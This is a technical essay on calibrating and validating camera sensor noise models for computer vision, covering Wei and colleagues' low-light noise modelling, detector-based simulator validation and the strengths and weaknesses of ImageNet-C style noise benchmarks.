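A conditional claim about a particular camera requires simulated noise that matches that camera's noise. Engineers first calibrate the noise model by estimating its parameters from test photographs. They then validate the model by comparing its output with real captures, either directly or by comparing the results that software produces from each.

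### Calibrating a noise model

Wei and colleagues calibrated a camera with two kinds of raw image. For flat-field frames, which show an evenly lit surface, they photographed white paper up close with the lens focused on infinity, which blurred the paper's texture. For bias frames, they capped the lens in a dark room and used the shortest exposure time, so the images contained almost nothing but errors from the electronics.

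Wei and colleagues estimate the gain from the flat-field frames. Every pixel in an evenly lit frame should read the same, so they take the median as the clean signal and the variance around it as noise. They plot variance against signal and fit a straight line. In the Poisson-Gaussian model the variance is a·x + b, so the line's slope, a, is the gain. For example, if the variance rises from 136 to 236 as the signal rises from 50 to 100 levels, the gain is 2 levels per electron.

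Comparing pixels within one frame counts fixed differences between them as noise. *Rawgment* (2022) instead describes photographing a colour chart 100 times in a row with an automatic-exposure pipeline's sensor and measuring how each pixel varies over time. Two such bursts gave 27,648 pairs of mean and variance at each gain setting.

Wei and colleagues estimate the other parameters from the bias frames. They first average each colour channel and subtract the black level recorded in the image's metadata, which gives the colour offset. Random errors barely affect this average, since with 3 million pixels per channel and noise of 10 levels, its standard error is only 0.006 levels.

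After removing the offset, they use a Fourier transform to look for stripes. Row noise appears in the transform as a bright vertical line. They then average each row, which removes most of the read noise but leaves the error shared by the whole row. The row averages pass a standard test for a Gaussian distribution, and their spread gives the row noise parameter.

After subtracting the row noise, Wei and colleagues still have to estimate the shape and scale of the read noise. They find the shape with a probability plot correlation coefficient. They sort the n remaining readings and pair each one with the value that a Tukey lambda distribution predicts for its rank, which for the i-th smallest is roughly Q((i − 0.5)/n), where Q is the distribution's quantile function. If the shape parameter L is right, the pairs lie close to a straight line. They try many values of L, keep the one with the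 highest correlation, and read the scale from the line's slope. In one example, the Tukey lambda distribution had an R² (the squared correlation) of 0.972, against 0.886 for a Gaussian.

However, R² is a poor guide to the tail because it is calculated from two sorted lists of values, which nearly always correlate strongly. Comparing a Gaussian with a large sample of logistic noise would give an R² of about 0.992, even though logistic noise has roughly 20,000 times as many pixels beyond six standard deviations. Choosing the L with the highest R² is sensible, but confirming how often extreme pixels occur requires counting them.

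Some sensors don't need a heavy-tailed noise model. *Rawgment* checked the distribution of its sensor's noise as well as the variance, and concluded that all the noise sources could be treated as Gaussian.

Longer exposures also require dark frames exposed long enough for dark current to build up. *An extensible software platform for automated operational and characterization testing* (2026) reports measurements from a scientific camera. The software measured a median noise of 3.74 levels (5.13 electrons) from 100 bias frames. Ten dark frames at each of eleven exposure times, from 0.1 to 600 seconds, gave an average dark current of 0.18 levels (0.25 electrons) per second. The spread between pixels was nine times this average, which suggests that a few hot pixels produce much of the dark current. The software classified 665 of the 250,000 analysed pixels as hot or bad.

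Camera makers can publish noise figures under EMVA 1288, a measurement standard from the European Machine Vision Association. EMVA describes how to derive a camera's gain, dark noise and quantum efficiency (the share of photons that the sensor turns into electrons) from a plot of noise against signal. The gain and dark noise are enough to set up a Poisson-Gaussian simulation, but not to choose the shape of the noise distribution's tail.

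The original EMVA 1288 standard assumed a linear sensor that does not preprocess its images. Jaehne explains in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* that this is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras, and that Release 4.0 of June 2021 added a more general method. According to F4News' *EMVA 1288 Release 4.0 is Official Now* (2021), the release also separates fixed differences into column, row and pixel parts, which helps developers simulate stripes.

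### Comparing noise statistics

The simplest validation compares the standard deviations of real and simulated pixels at the same brightness. *Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box* (2021) uses a small box whose contents and lighting the researchers recreated in software. They compared three regions with matching averages and found that the simulation was slightly too noisy in the brighter ones. *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (2022) uses the same kind of check over a wider brightness range.

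*MERIT* (2026) uses the relation between brightness and noise variance as a training target for software that converts one sensor's raw images into another's. Matching this relation gets the amount of noise right but doesn't determine how often extreme noise values occur.

A histogram comparison also takes the distribution's shape into account. Researchers usually summarise it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

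D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i))

P(i) is the share of real noise values that fall into bin i of the histogram, and Q(i) is the share of simulated ones. The result is zero if the histograms are identical.

Much of this work uses SIDD, which contains about 24,000 pairs of noisy and clean images from five smartphones. *Learning Camera-Aware Noise Models* (2020) used SIDD to compare its own generator with Gaussian noise, Poisson-Gaussian noise and Noise Flow, which had been the best learned generator for about a year. The new generator's noise had the lowest divergence from the real noise.

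*sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) compares simulated and real noise separately for each of five phones. Its generator, NAFlow, had a better average across the phones than competitors from 2021 to 2023. One competitor, which trains a separate model for each phone, may still be more realistic on some of them, so a claim about one phone should be based on that phone's result.

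Simulated noise can have a very low divergence from real noise and still have a badly wrong tail, because extreme pixels are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the divergence. For example, the divergence between logistic noise and a Gaussian of the same variance is only 0.014, about as much as a 13 per cent error in the standard deviation of Gaussian noise would cause.

A histogram also doesn't record where the errors are. If a developer shuffles the pixels of a real dark frame, the histogram stays the same and the divergence is zero, but the stripes and clusters of defects are gone. A network that reacts to stripes could behave very differently on the two images.

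The reference data can also be wrong, so a generator that has learned the errors in SIDD's supposedly clean images scores better for reproducing them. *Dark Noise Diffusion* adds two checks to the histogram comparison: the mean and variance of the noise at each clean pixel value, and the performance of a denoiser trained on the generated images.

### Training a denoiser on simulated noise

Denoising tests check whether simulated noise is realistic enough to train a network for real photographs. Wei and colleagues collected the Extreme Low-light Denoising (ELD) dataset for such tests in 2020. They photographed ten indoor scenes with each of four cameras, fixed in turn to an optical table. For each scene, they took well-exposed reference images and dark images with 100 or 200 times less exposure than normal for the ISO setting. They used three ISO values, for a total of 240 pairs of dark and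 reference images. They took a second reference image at the end to detect any camera movement or change in the light.

They trained the same denoising network several times, changing only the source of the noise. One version used real pairs of dark and bright photographs from See-in-the-Dark (SID), an earlier dataset taken with a Sony camera. The others used SID's bright images with simulated noise added. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better) on the darker ELD images. The last column comes from the 2021 extension, which added the colour offset.

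| Test camera | Gaussian | Poisson-Gaussian | Real Sony pairs | Full model, 2020 | With colour offset, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony A7S2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Nikon D850 | 36.7 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Canon 70D | 37.5 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| Canon 700D | 37.7 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 38.2 |

The benefit of detailed modelling depended heavily on the camera. The 2021 model outperformed the Poisson-Gaussian model by 4.5 decibels on the Sony but by only 0.3 on the Canon 700D, where the 2020 model had done worse than the Poisson-Gaussian model. For the Canon cameras, training on real Sony pairs gave worse results than training on even plain Gaussian noise. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the network having adapted to the Sony's noise. The simulated noise had an advantage in this comparison because they had calibrated it on the cameras in the test.

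The comparison with real pairs was fairer on SID's own Sony photographs. At 250-fold brightening, a denoiser trained on simulated noise from the 2021 model and one trained on real pairs both scored 40.6 decibels. So good simulated noise can replace real pairs from the same camera for training a denoiser.

This result doesn't establish that a detector would fail equally often on real and simulated images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio depends on the average squared error over all pixels, so a serious error in a small area can barely change it. If a denoiser erases a distant pedestrian of 10 by 25 pixels from a 12-megapixel image, and its error on those pixels is ten times its typical error, the ratio falls by less than 0.01 decibels.

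The noise model with the better denoising score can be the worse one for object detection, as Wei and colleagues' results show. On the SID photographs, a denoiser trained on Noise Flow's output scored 0.1 to 1.3 decibels higher than one trained on Poisson-Gaussian noise, depending on the brightening. But an object detector recognised 2.8 objects per image after the Noise Flow denoiser, against 3.2 after the Poisson-Gaussian one. It recognised 3.4 after the denoiser trained on the full noise model, and 4.2 in the well-exposed originals.

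Noise Flow also transferred poorly. Wei and colleagues trained it on SID, then used the ELD dataset to test a denoiser trained on its simulated noise. That denoiser did worse than one trained on Poisson-Gaussian noise on three of the four cameras, including the Sony A7S2, the camera model used for SID.

Denoising scores also respond only weakly to calibration errors. When Wei and colleagues replaced a camera's noise parameters with those of the other three cameras, the results were comparable. They also tested a Fuji camera that they had never calibrated. At 250-fold brightening, their denoiser scored 38.3 decibels, compared with 38.6 for one trained on real Fuji pairs and 34.9 for one trained on Poisson-Gaussian noise. This tolerance is convenient for building a denoiser, but if another camera's parameters give nearly the same score, the score can't confirm that the parameters are right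 for this camera. A vision system's failure rate may depend on them much more.

### An incomplete model that had passed its test

The colour offset shows how an incomplete noise model can pass validation. In 2020, Wei and colleagues assumed that read noise averages zero, which leaves out the offset. On indoor SID photographs brightened 250-fold, their model scored 37.13 decibels, against 37.08 for real pairs, so the comparison did not reveal the omission.

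A year later, they averaged the colour channels of their bias frames and found offsets far too large to be chance. They also added outdoor scenes to the SID test, and on this larger set, including the offset in the noise model improved the result by 2.2 decibels at 250-fold brightening. The 2020 model, which lacked only the offset, would therefore probably have fallen about 2 decibels short of real pairs.

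Bias frames could have revealed the offset in 2020 as well, but the procedure set the mean to zero instead of measuring it. A validation can only find errors that affect what it measures, under the conditions it includes. The offset would have been negligible in ordinary light, so the zero-mean model was still useful, but it was valid over a narrower range of conditions than the first test suggested.

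### Comparing an object detector's results

If a claim is about a detector, it makes sense to run the detector on both real and simulated images. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, developed a way to do this that doesn't require exactly matched pairs of images. They used a one-sixth-scale autonomous vehicle that follows a course between small red and green cones.

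For each cone, they calculated the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 for a perfect detection. Cones are harder to detect in some surroundings, so they cut a 120 × 120-pixel patch around each cone and compared it only with patches that had a similar arrangement of cones.

Within each group of similar patches, they compared the detector's real and simulated scores by the Wasserstein distance:

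W₁ = ∫ |F_real(s) − F_sim(s)| ds

F(s) is the share of cones with a score of s or less. The distance is the average amount by which the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every real cone scores 0.8, while half the simulated ones score 0.7 and half 0.9, both averages are 0.8 but the distance is 0.1. Elmquist and colleagues averaged the distances over all groups.

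They found that how realistic the simulator appeared depended on the detector used to test it. One detector, trained on real images, performed almost identically on real and simulated pictures of their laboratory. The other, trained on simulated images, did much worse on the real pictures. Validating a simulator with one detector therefore doesn't validate it for another, which would be a problem for a claim that ranks detectors.

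The simulation contained no noise, so the close match for the real-trained detector did not validate a noise model either. The simulation could predict this detector's behaviour in a well-lit laboratory without modelling noise.

The method also excludes cones that have no match. About half the laboratory cones could be matched between real and simulated images, compared with about 60 per cent between two sets from the same source. In the hallway images, the excluded cones tended to be in more complex arrangements, where a detector may well fail more often.

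Rare failures hardly affect the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a detector scores 0.8 on every cone it finds and 0 on every cone it misses. If it misses 1 per cent of real cones and 2 per cent of simulated ones, the distance is 0.008, which looks like an excellent match even though the simulated miss rate is twice the real one. A developer who wants to claim a miss rate should compare the simulated and real miss rates directly.

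Elmquist and colleagues used this method to compare camera components in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, the study in which mild noise had mattered little. When they used the detector trained on real cone images, ignoring lens distortion made the simulation far less realistic. They also trained a separate detector on each version of the simulation. For most versions, including the noisy one, the detector's scores on simulated and real images differed by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was much larger when they left out the real camera's colour cast.

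A repeat of the study used street scenes, with images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* as the simulation and Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs, as the reference. The added noise made the simulation slightly less realistic for a network trained on Cityscapes, probably because it was about five times stronger than the noise left in the real images after processing. Noise from a generic formula can therefore make a simulation worse if the camera's image signal processor (ISP) has already removed most of the sensor's noise.

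A simulation can also match real noise variance without matching real task performance. In *TaCOS*, Yan and Dansereau (2024) photographed a chart of grey bars with a calibrated camera and found good agreement between real and simulated variance. They then compared three cameras by how reliably software could track small features from frame to frame. The simulation ranked the cameras correctly but overestimated the performance of all three. Yan and Dansereau attribute the difference to flaws in their printed test target.

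The simulation therefore supported a ranking of the three cameras but not an absolute performance figure. Even a random order would be right one time in six. Because the ranking covered only cameras, it provides no direct evidence that the simulator would rank vision models correctly.

### Training on simulated sensor effects

Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) tested whether simulated sensor effects help networks transfer from computer-generated training images to real ones. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, they added colour fringes, blur, exposure changes, Poisson-Gaussian noise and colour shifts to images of virtual streets. They trained car detectors on the original and altered images together, then tested them on 1,480 real photographs from KITTI, a driving dataset.

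For detectors trained on about 21,000 images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated imitation of KITTI, the effects raised average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections) from 58.3 to 62.5 per cent. For the same number of images from *Grand Theft Auto*, they raised it from 49.8 to 55.9 per cent. A detector trained on only 2,975 Virtual KITTI images and their altered copies reached 61.9 per cent, higher than the one trained on all 21,000 without the effects.

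On the smaller Virtual KITTI set, sensor noise alone raised precision by 4.0 percentage points, less than colour fringes (6.5) or blur (5.1). On the full sets, plain Gaussian noise lowered precision by 1.3 points for Virtual KITTI but raised it by 2.2 for *Grand Theft Auto*. This suggests that the realistic sensor noise was better than Gaussian noise, although the training sets differed in size.

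Carlson and colleagues chose the strength of each effect by looking for the best detection results and realistic-looking images, not by calibrating it to KITTI's camera. The gains may therefore come partly from the variety of effects, since a detector trained on many kinds of degradation relies less on fine detail.

In *Augmenting Simulation Data with Sensor Effects for Improved Domain Transfer*, Berlier, Bhatt and Matuszek (2022) compared simple noise with effects modelled on data from a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth. They judged each approach by how well a network classified real objects and how well a robot understood people's descriptions of objects. Their pilot study found benefits from modelling sensor noise.

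Later work has often combined noise with so many other changes that its effect is impossible to isolate. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) added Gaussian noise, blur and colour fringes to rendered street scenes and tuned them to resemble Cityscapes. Of four computer-generated training sets, this one gave the best results on three of five real datasets, but the sets also differed in streets, lighting and pedestrians.

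Images that are good for training are not necessarily good for testing, so training experiments can't replace a check of simulated test results. In Elmquist and colleagues' street study, matching the white balance of the game images to Cityscapes made them a slightly more realistic test for a network trained on real photographs. But a network trained on the matched images showed a larger difference between its simulated and real performance than one trained on the unaltered images.

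### How far a calibration extends

A calibration covers the settings at which the camera was measured, and extending it to other settings requires further evidence. Wei and colleagues treat noise parameters as generally constant at a fixed ISO value. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that, for accurate work in low light, calibration must also account for exposure time, sensor temperature, aperture, and the combination of lens and filter.

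Sensor temperature matters more in long exposures. If the scientific camera with a dark current of 0.25 electrons per second had a sensor 30 °C warmer, its dark current would rise to between 3 and 8 electrons per second, assuming that it doubles every 6 to 8 °C. Over a 1/30-second exposure, that would add less than 0.3 electrons, far below the read noise of about 5 electrons. Over 10 seconds, it would add 30 to 80 electrons, and a calibration from the cooler sensor would be useless. Hot pixels would be more conspicuous at either exposure time.

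Developers can test an extrapolation by predicting the noise at new settings before they measure it. *Multiplexed Illumination for Classifying Visually Similar Objects* (2020) describes such a test. The researchers calibrated a camera at a gain of 15 decibels and an exposure of 30 milliseconds. They calculated its noise at three other settings, with gains from 6 to 17.5 decibels and exposures from 84 to 22.5 milliseconds, and then measured the noise at each. This is a stronger test than checking the fit at the original setting, but it covers only one camera. Another unit of the same model has its own defects, and sensors change as they age.

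### What a validation report needs to contain

To support a conditional claim about a named camera, a report should first give the camera model, the number of units measured, the firmware, the lens, and the ranges of ISO, exposure time and sensor temperature that the developers covered. It should state whether the captures are raw images or finished pictures. If the detector receives finished pictures, the comparison has to include the camera's own ISP.

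The report should then compare the noise model with captures the developers did not use for calibration. It should cover the average of each colour channel, the variance at each brightness, stripes, the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and errors that persist from frame to frame. If the claim depends on extreme pixels, the report should give the actual count of pixels beyond stated thresholds. A hundred bias frames from a 12-megapixel sensor contain 1.2 billion readings, so an error that occurs once in ten million readings should appear about 120 times. If most of those errors come from the same few pixels, the simulation should keep those pixels in the same positions across frames.

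The most important check compares the detector's failure rates on simulated and real noise. The ELD procedure suits this because it produces a bright and a dark photograph of the same scene. Developers could add simulated noise to a darkened copy of the bright photograph, then count the detector's misses on this copy and on the real dark photograph. Since the scene is the same, a difference would point to the noise model or the simulated processing. Repeated real captures would show how much the result varies by chance.

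Ten indoor scenes would be far too few. If the miss rate is around 4 per cent, measuring the difference in miss rate between the two sets to within 1 percentage point takes about 3,000 pedestrians per set when the sets are independent. Using the same pedestrians in both sets can reduce that number if the detector tends to miss the same ones in each.

A well-supported claim might read: "On three units of camera X, at ISO 1600 to 3200, exposures up to 1/30 second and sensor temperatures of 10 to 40 °C, the detector missed 4.0 per cent of pedestrians under our noise model. In matching real captures it missed 4.6 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 1.6 percentage points." The developers could also report a failure rate under the noise model at ISO 12,800 or 60 °C, but they would have no evidence that the model matches the camera's noise under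 those conditions.

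## What benchmarks with synthetic noise measure

Calibrating a noise model takes a camera and careful measurements. A developer can instead download a ready-made benchmark of corrupted pictures and compare the system's accuracy with published results. Most such benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied fifteen synthetic corruptions, at five severity levels each, to the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three of the corruptions are Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise. The other twelve imitate blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

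### The three noise operators

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) rebuilt the three noise operators, the rules that turn a clean pixel value into a noisy one, to test networks on small images. They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, applied the noise, clipped anything outside that range and rounded to 8 bits. Their first five severity levels are the same as ImageNet-C's.

| Operator | New value for a clean value x | Parameter at levels 1 to 5 |
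|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x + n, with n ~ N(0, σ²) | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot | P/c, with P ~ Poisson(c·x) | c = 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse | 0 or 1 with probability p, otherwise x | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |

All three draw a separate error for each colour value of each pixel in a finished picture, so they leave out stripes and the correlations that demosaicing creates.

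The Gaussian operator also adds very strong noise. At level 1, σ is about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, eight times the noise that Elmquist and colleagues added to their simulated camera. At level 5, clipping turns about 19 per cent of the values in a mid-grey area pure black or white. On a 0 to 1 scale, it also raises the average of a black area from 0 to 0.15 and lowers the average of a white area from 1 to 0.85, so the test reduces contrast as well as adding noise.

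The shot noise operator looks more physical, because c is the number of photons that a white pixel would receive. But finished pictures have been through a gamma curve, and their values are no longer proportional to light. Under the operator, the noise has a standard deviation of √(x/c), so a pixel with a value of 0.25 gets half as much noise as a white one. In a camera, the photon count is proportional to roughly x^2.2, and the gamma curve then stretches the dark tones. If a white pixel receives N photons, and N is large, the standard deviation in the finished picture is about

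x^(−0.1) / (2.2·√N)

The pixel at 0.25 then has 15 per cent more noise than the white one, and read noise adds to the difference. The operator therefore makes bright areas the noisiest when they should be slightly cleaner. The Gaussian operator, with its constant σ, is closer to real shot noise in this respect.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say impulse noise imitates bit errors, and Cohen and Gilmore say it also imitates dead pixels. It damages at least one colour value in about 9 per cent of pixels at level 1 and 61 per cent at level 5. A sensor has far fewer defects, and they stay in the same place from picture to picture. Impulse noise is also a poor substitute for heavy-tailed noise, because even level 1 replaces colour values 800 times as often as logistic read noise exceeds six standard deviations. None of the three operators lets a developer vary the tail gradually.

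Hendrycks and Dietterich add noise after shrinking each picture to roughly the network's input size, whereas a camera's noise is there before the photograph is shrunk. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph until its short side is 256 pixels averages blocks of about 12 × 12 pixels, which cuts independent noise to about a twelfth. To have a σ of 0.08 (level 1) after shrinking, the original would need a σ of about 0.94, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Averaging would remove less of any correlated noise, and a system that reads full-resolution crops would receive all the noise. For a network that takes shrunken photographs, though, even level 1 represents an extremely dark scene.

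### The error score

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error of classifier f on corruption c is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates of f at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The average over all fifteen corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 80 per cent on Gaussian noise, 82 on shot noise and 83 on impulse noise, with an mCE of 76.7.

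These scores are percentages of AlexNet's error rate, not error rates themselves. AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6 per cent, according to *VITA* (2022), so ResNet-50's score of 80 means an error rate of 71 per cent. That agrees with the 29.3 per cent accuracy that Rusak, Schott and colleagues measured in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

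Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures. Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's error by about 47 percentage points, from 23.9 to 70.7 per cent, and AlexNet's by 45, from 43.5 to 88.6. By this measure, ResNet-50, the newer network, was slightly less robust. But AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. It lost 80 per cent of its correct answers and ResNet-50 lost 61 per cent, so ResNet-50 was more robust in proportional terms. Anyone who ranks networks by robustness should therefore state whether they are comparing error rates, percentage points lost or the share of correct answers lost.

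The mCE also doesn't measure how often a system will fail in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all fifteen corruptions equally. Noise always counts for a fifth of the score, even for a camera that only works in daylight. The mCE also weights the five severity levels equally, although mild noise is much more common than noise that nearly hides the scene.

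### What a severity level means

Many developers have written their own versions of these corruptions, usually with levels numbered 1 to 5. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how strong the levels are in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They applied operators from three sources to the 5,000 validation pictures of COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Nineteen operators came from ImageNet-C and its extensions, and 24 came from research on image quality, which studies how good a picture looks to people. The other 16 simulate damage to cameras and their electronics. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels for five of them, where a lower number means a stronger distortion.

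| Operator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| White noise, image-quality set | 30.2 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| Impulse noise, ImageNet-C | 20.0 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Impulse noise, image-quality set | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CMOS sensor damage, camera-fault set | 23.1 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 15.3 | 14.3 |

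At level 3, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise produces errors three times as large as those from the image-quality set's white noise. That set's strongest white noise falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. A claim of robustness "up to severity 5" could therefore refer to very different amounts of noise, depending on the dataset.

Becker and colleagues explain that 50 decibels means the picture has not measurably changed, so the row of 50s shows that this impulse operator did nothing at any level. The most likely cause is a software fault, such as a mismatch between pixel values that run to 1 and those that run to 255. The JPEG operator in the same set measured 4.9 decibels at its mildest level, compared with 28.1 for ImageNet-C's, which also points to a fault. A developer who used the impulse operator without measuring its output would report perfect robustness to impulse noise.

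Becker and colleagues also used two measures meant to capture more than the size of the errors. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two pictures. The measures can rank distortions differently. By peak signal-to-noise ratio and LPIPS, ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise distorts a picture more than its mildest fog. By SSIM, the fog is worse, with a loss of 0.16 against 0.07 for the noise. Becker and colleagues use all three measures to describe distortions, and warn against using them to predict how much a detector's performance will drop.

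They also classify every operator by its cause (the environment, the sensor and optics, the ISP, or data transfer) and its appearance (such as noise, blur, compression or a change in brightness). All three ImageNet-C noise operators count as noise caused by the sensor. A failure of the ISP's bad-pixel correction also looks like noise but has a different cause, so an engineer would fix it in a different place. The classification is based on what an operator is meant to imitate, so it doesn't show that the imitation is accurate.

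The resulting benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies one corruption at a time and measures how far a detector's average precision falls. With the YOLOv10-m detector, the ImageNet-C operators generally caused larger losses than image-quality operators at the same level, which is unsurprising for noise given the measured strengths. The simulated camera faults also caused abrupt failures that the other two sets did not reproduce well. Becker and colleagues ask developers to report which implementation they used and the measured strength of each level. Reporting both would make most of these differences visible.

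### How recent models do

Noise still reduces the accuracy of newer models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that links images to text, on 19 ImageNet-C corruptions. Gaussian noise noticeably reduced its accuracy from severity level 3, and shot noise from level 4. Only these two corruptions had a consistent effect when the researchers replaced the network that processes the images. They left out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object, which makes a wrong answer weak evidence about the model.

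*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers far more models, with 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category. The detector tests include eight corruptions from a newer set, among them simulated high-ISO noise and low light. Accuracy on ordinary pictures had risen over the years, but robustness had not kept pace. Segmentation models built on transformers, a newer type of network, withstood corruption better than those built on convolutional networks. Even InternImage, one of the most robust segmentation models, lost a significant part of its accuracy.

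The robustness score in that comparison is a model's result on whichever corruption hurts it most. This is a sensible measure of worst-case performance, but readers can learn little from it about noise. If fog is a detector's worst corruption, its performance on noise could improve greatly without changing the score.

### Whether robustness to one noise carries over to another

Developers can improve a noise score by adding noise to the training pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but allow other distortions, including uniform noise, whose errors are spread evenly over a fixed range. How useful the score is depends on whether the network has learned to cope with noise in general or only with the kind used in training.

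In early tests, training on one kind of noise did little to prepare a network for another. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. A network trained on uniform noise did little better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and the reverse was also true. They then trained networks on every distortion except one of these two noises. These networks did well on the eight distortions they had seen, but their accuracy on the one left out was only 11 to 14 per cent. Guessing among the sixteen categories would give about 6 per cent.

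Two years later, Rusak and colleagues got a much better result with the same type of network. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean pictures and trained it further with Gaussian noise in half of the pictures. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five levels. The speckle noise in the second row is Gaussian noise that grows in proportion to brightness, and the last column averages the twelve corruptions other than noise.

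| Additional training | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Fog | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 27 | 24 | 46 | 42 |
| Speckle noise | 55 | 58 | 49 | 46 | 45 |
| Gaussian noise, the test's five levels | 67 | 65 | 64 | 45 | 45 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 44 | 47 |

Training on one type of noise helped with all three, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed (75.9 per cent with σ = 0.5, against 76.1 before). Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2018 result mainly to the far stronger noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. The training procedure also mattered. Ford and colleagues found little benefit in 2019 when they trained a different network from scratch with noise in every picture, and Rusak and colleagues also got worse results when they trained from scratch.

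The table also shows that choosing a network by its noise score can mean choosing one that does worse on other corruptions. The network trained on the same five noise levels used in the test beat the σ = 0.5 network by 6 to 9 percentage points on noise, but did 2 points worse on the other corruptions.

A ban on training with the test corruptions gives only limited protection. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it took before a network misclassified half of the test pictures. The original network needed practically the same amount of Gaussian noise as uniform noise, and so did the network trained on Gaussian noise. Training on uniform noise, which the rules allow, would therefore probably improve results on the Gaussian test nearly as much as training on the banned Gaussian noise.

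In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie measured how similarly a neural network represents training distortions and test corruptions, and found that training helped most when the two were alike. They also built versions of the benchmarks with ten new corruptions, which Becker and colleagues describe as chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Recent training methods did markedly worse on the new corruptions, so part of their earlier success had come from training on distortions that resembled the test corruptions.

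In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cope with simulated sensor faults, including patches of low-light noise. When they tested it on new routes and new fault severities, it got better driving scores than the systems they compared it with. But the faults in training and testing came largely from the same simulator, which Tao and colleagues describe as an incomplete model of real sensor failures. The result supports a claim limited to those faults, and doesn't show how the car would handle kinds of noise the simulator lacks.

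Cohen and Gilmore added no pixel noise in training, so their network could not have adapted to the test noise. Instead, they changed the network so that fixed rules regulate each unit according to its neighbours. Resistance to all three noise types improved substantially on average, though accuracy on clean pictures fell somewhat. However, the gain was shown only on small pictures with independent errors.

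### Following up a failure and interpreting a pass

These benchmarks work well for comparing models under a fixed condition. They need no camera and no new labels, and anyone can repeat the test on the same files. Each picture exists with and without noise, so a drop in accuracy must come from the noise. With 50,000 pictures, chance shifts an accuracy figure by at most about 0.4 percentage points either way. The benchmarks also exposed a real weakness in the networks. Rusak and colleagues cite two studies in which people and networks tried to recognise the same distorted pictures, and the networks' accuracy fell much faster as the distortion grew.

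A failure on a synthetic-noise benchmark is worth investigating, though its cause may not arise in use. The developer can check whether the object is still visible in the corrupted images, and measure the distortion to rule out a fault in the corruption operator. They can then add calibrated noise to raw images and process them with the camera's own image signal processor (ISP). If the failure disappears, the cause may have been noise that the ISP would have removed. If it remains, the developer knows which conditions to photograph with the real camera.

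Some researchers think that ImageNet-C makes systems look worse than they are. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the argument that the benchmark gives a model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if the model encounters the same one repeatedly. A camera operating at night produces similar noise for hours, and a system could use those frames to adjust itself. This objection matters only for systems that adapt, because repeated exposure to the same noise doesn't improve a model with fixed settings.

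Because the benchmark's noise is much stronger than most camera noise, a pass can reasonably be read as a safety margin for weaker noise of the same kind, but less so for noise with a different structure. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate noise that was as damaging as possible while remaining independent from pixel to pixel. The original ResNet-50 misclassified half of the test pictures once the typical pixel error reached 0.10 with Gaussian noise, but 0.04 was enough with the learned noise. Training on Gaussian noise roughly doubled both figures, so the network still tolerated less than half as much learned noise as Gaussian noise. Camera noise is not designed to fool a network, but the experiment shows that the amount of noise alone does not determine how many mistakes a network makes.

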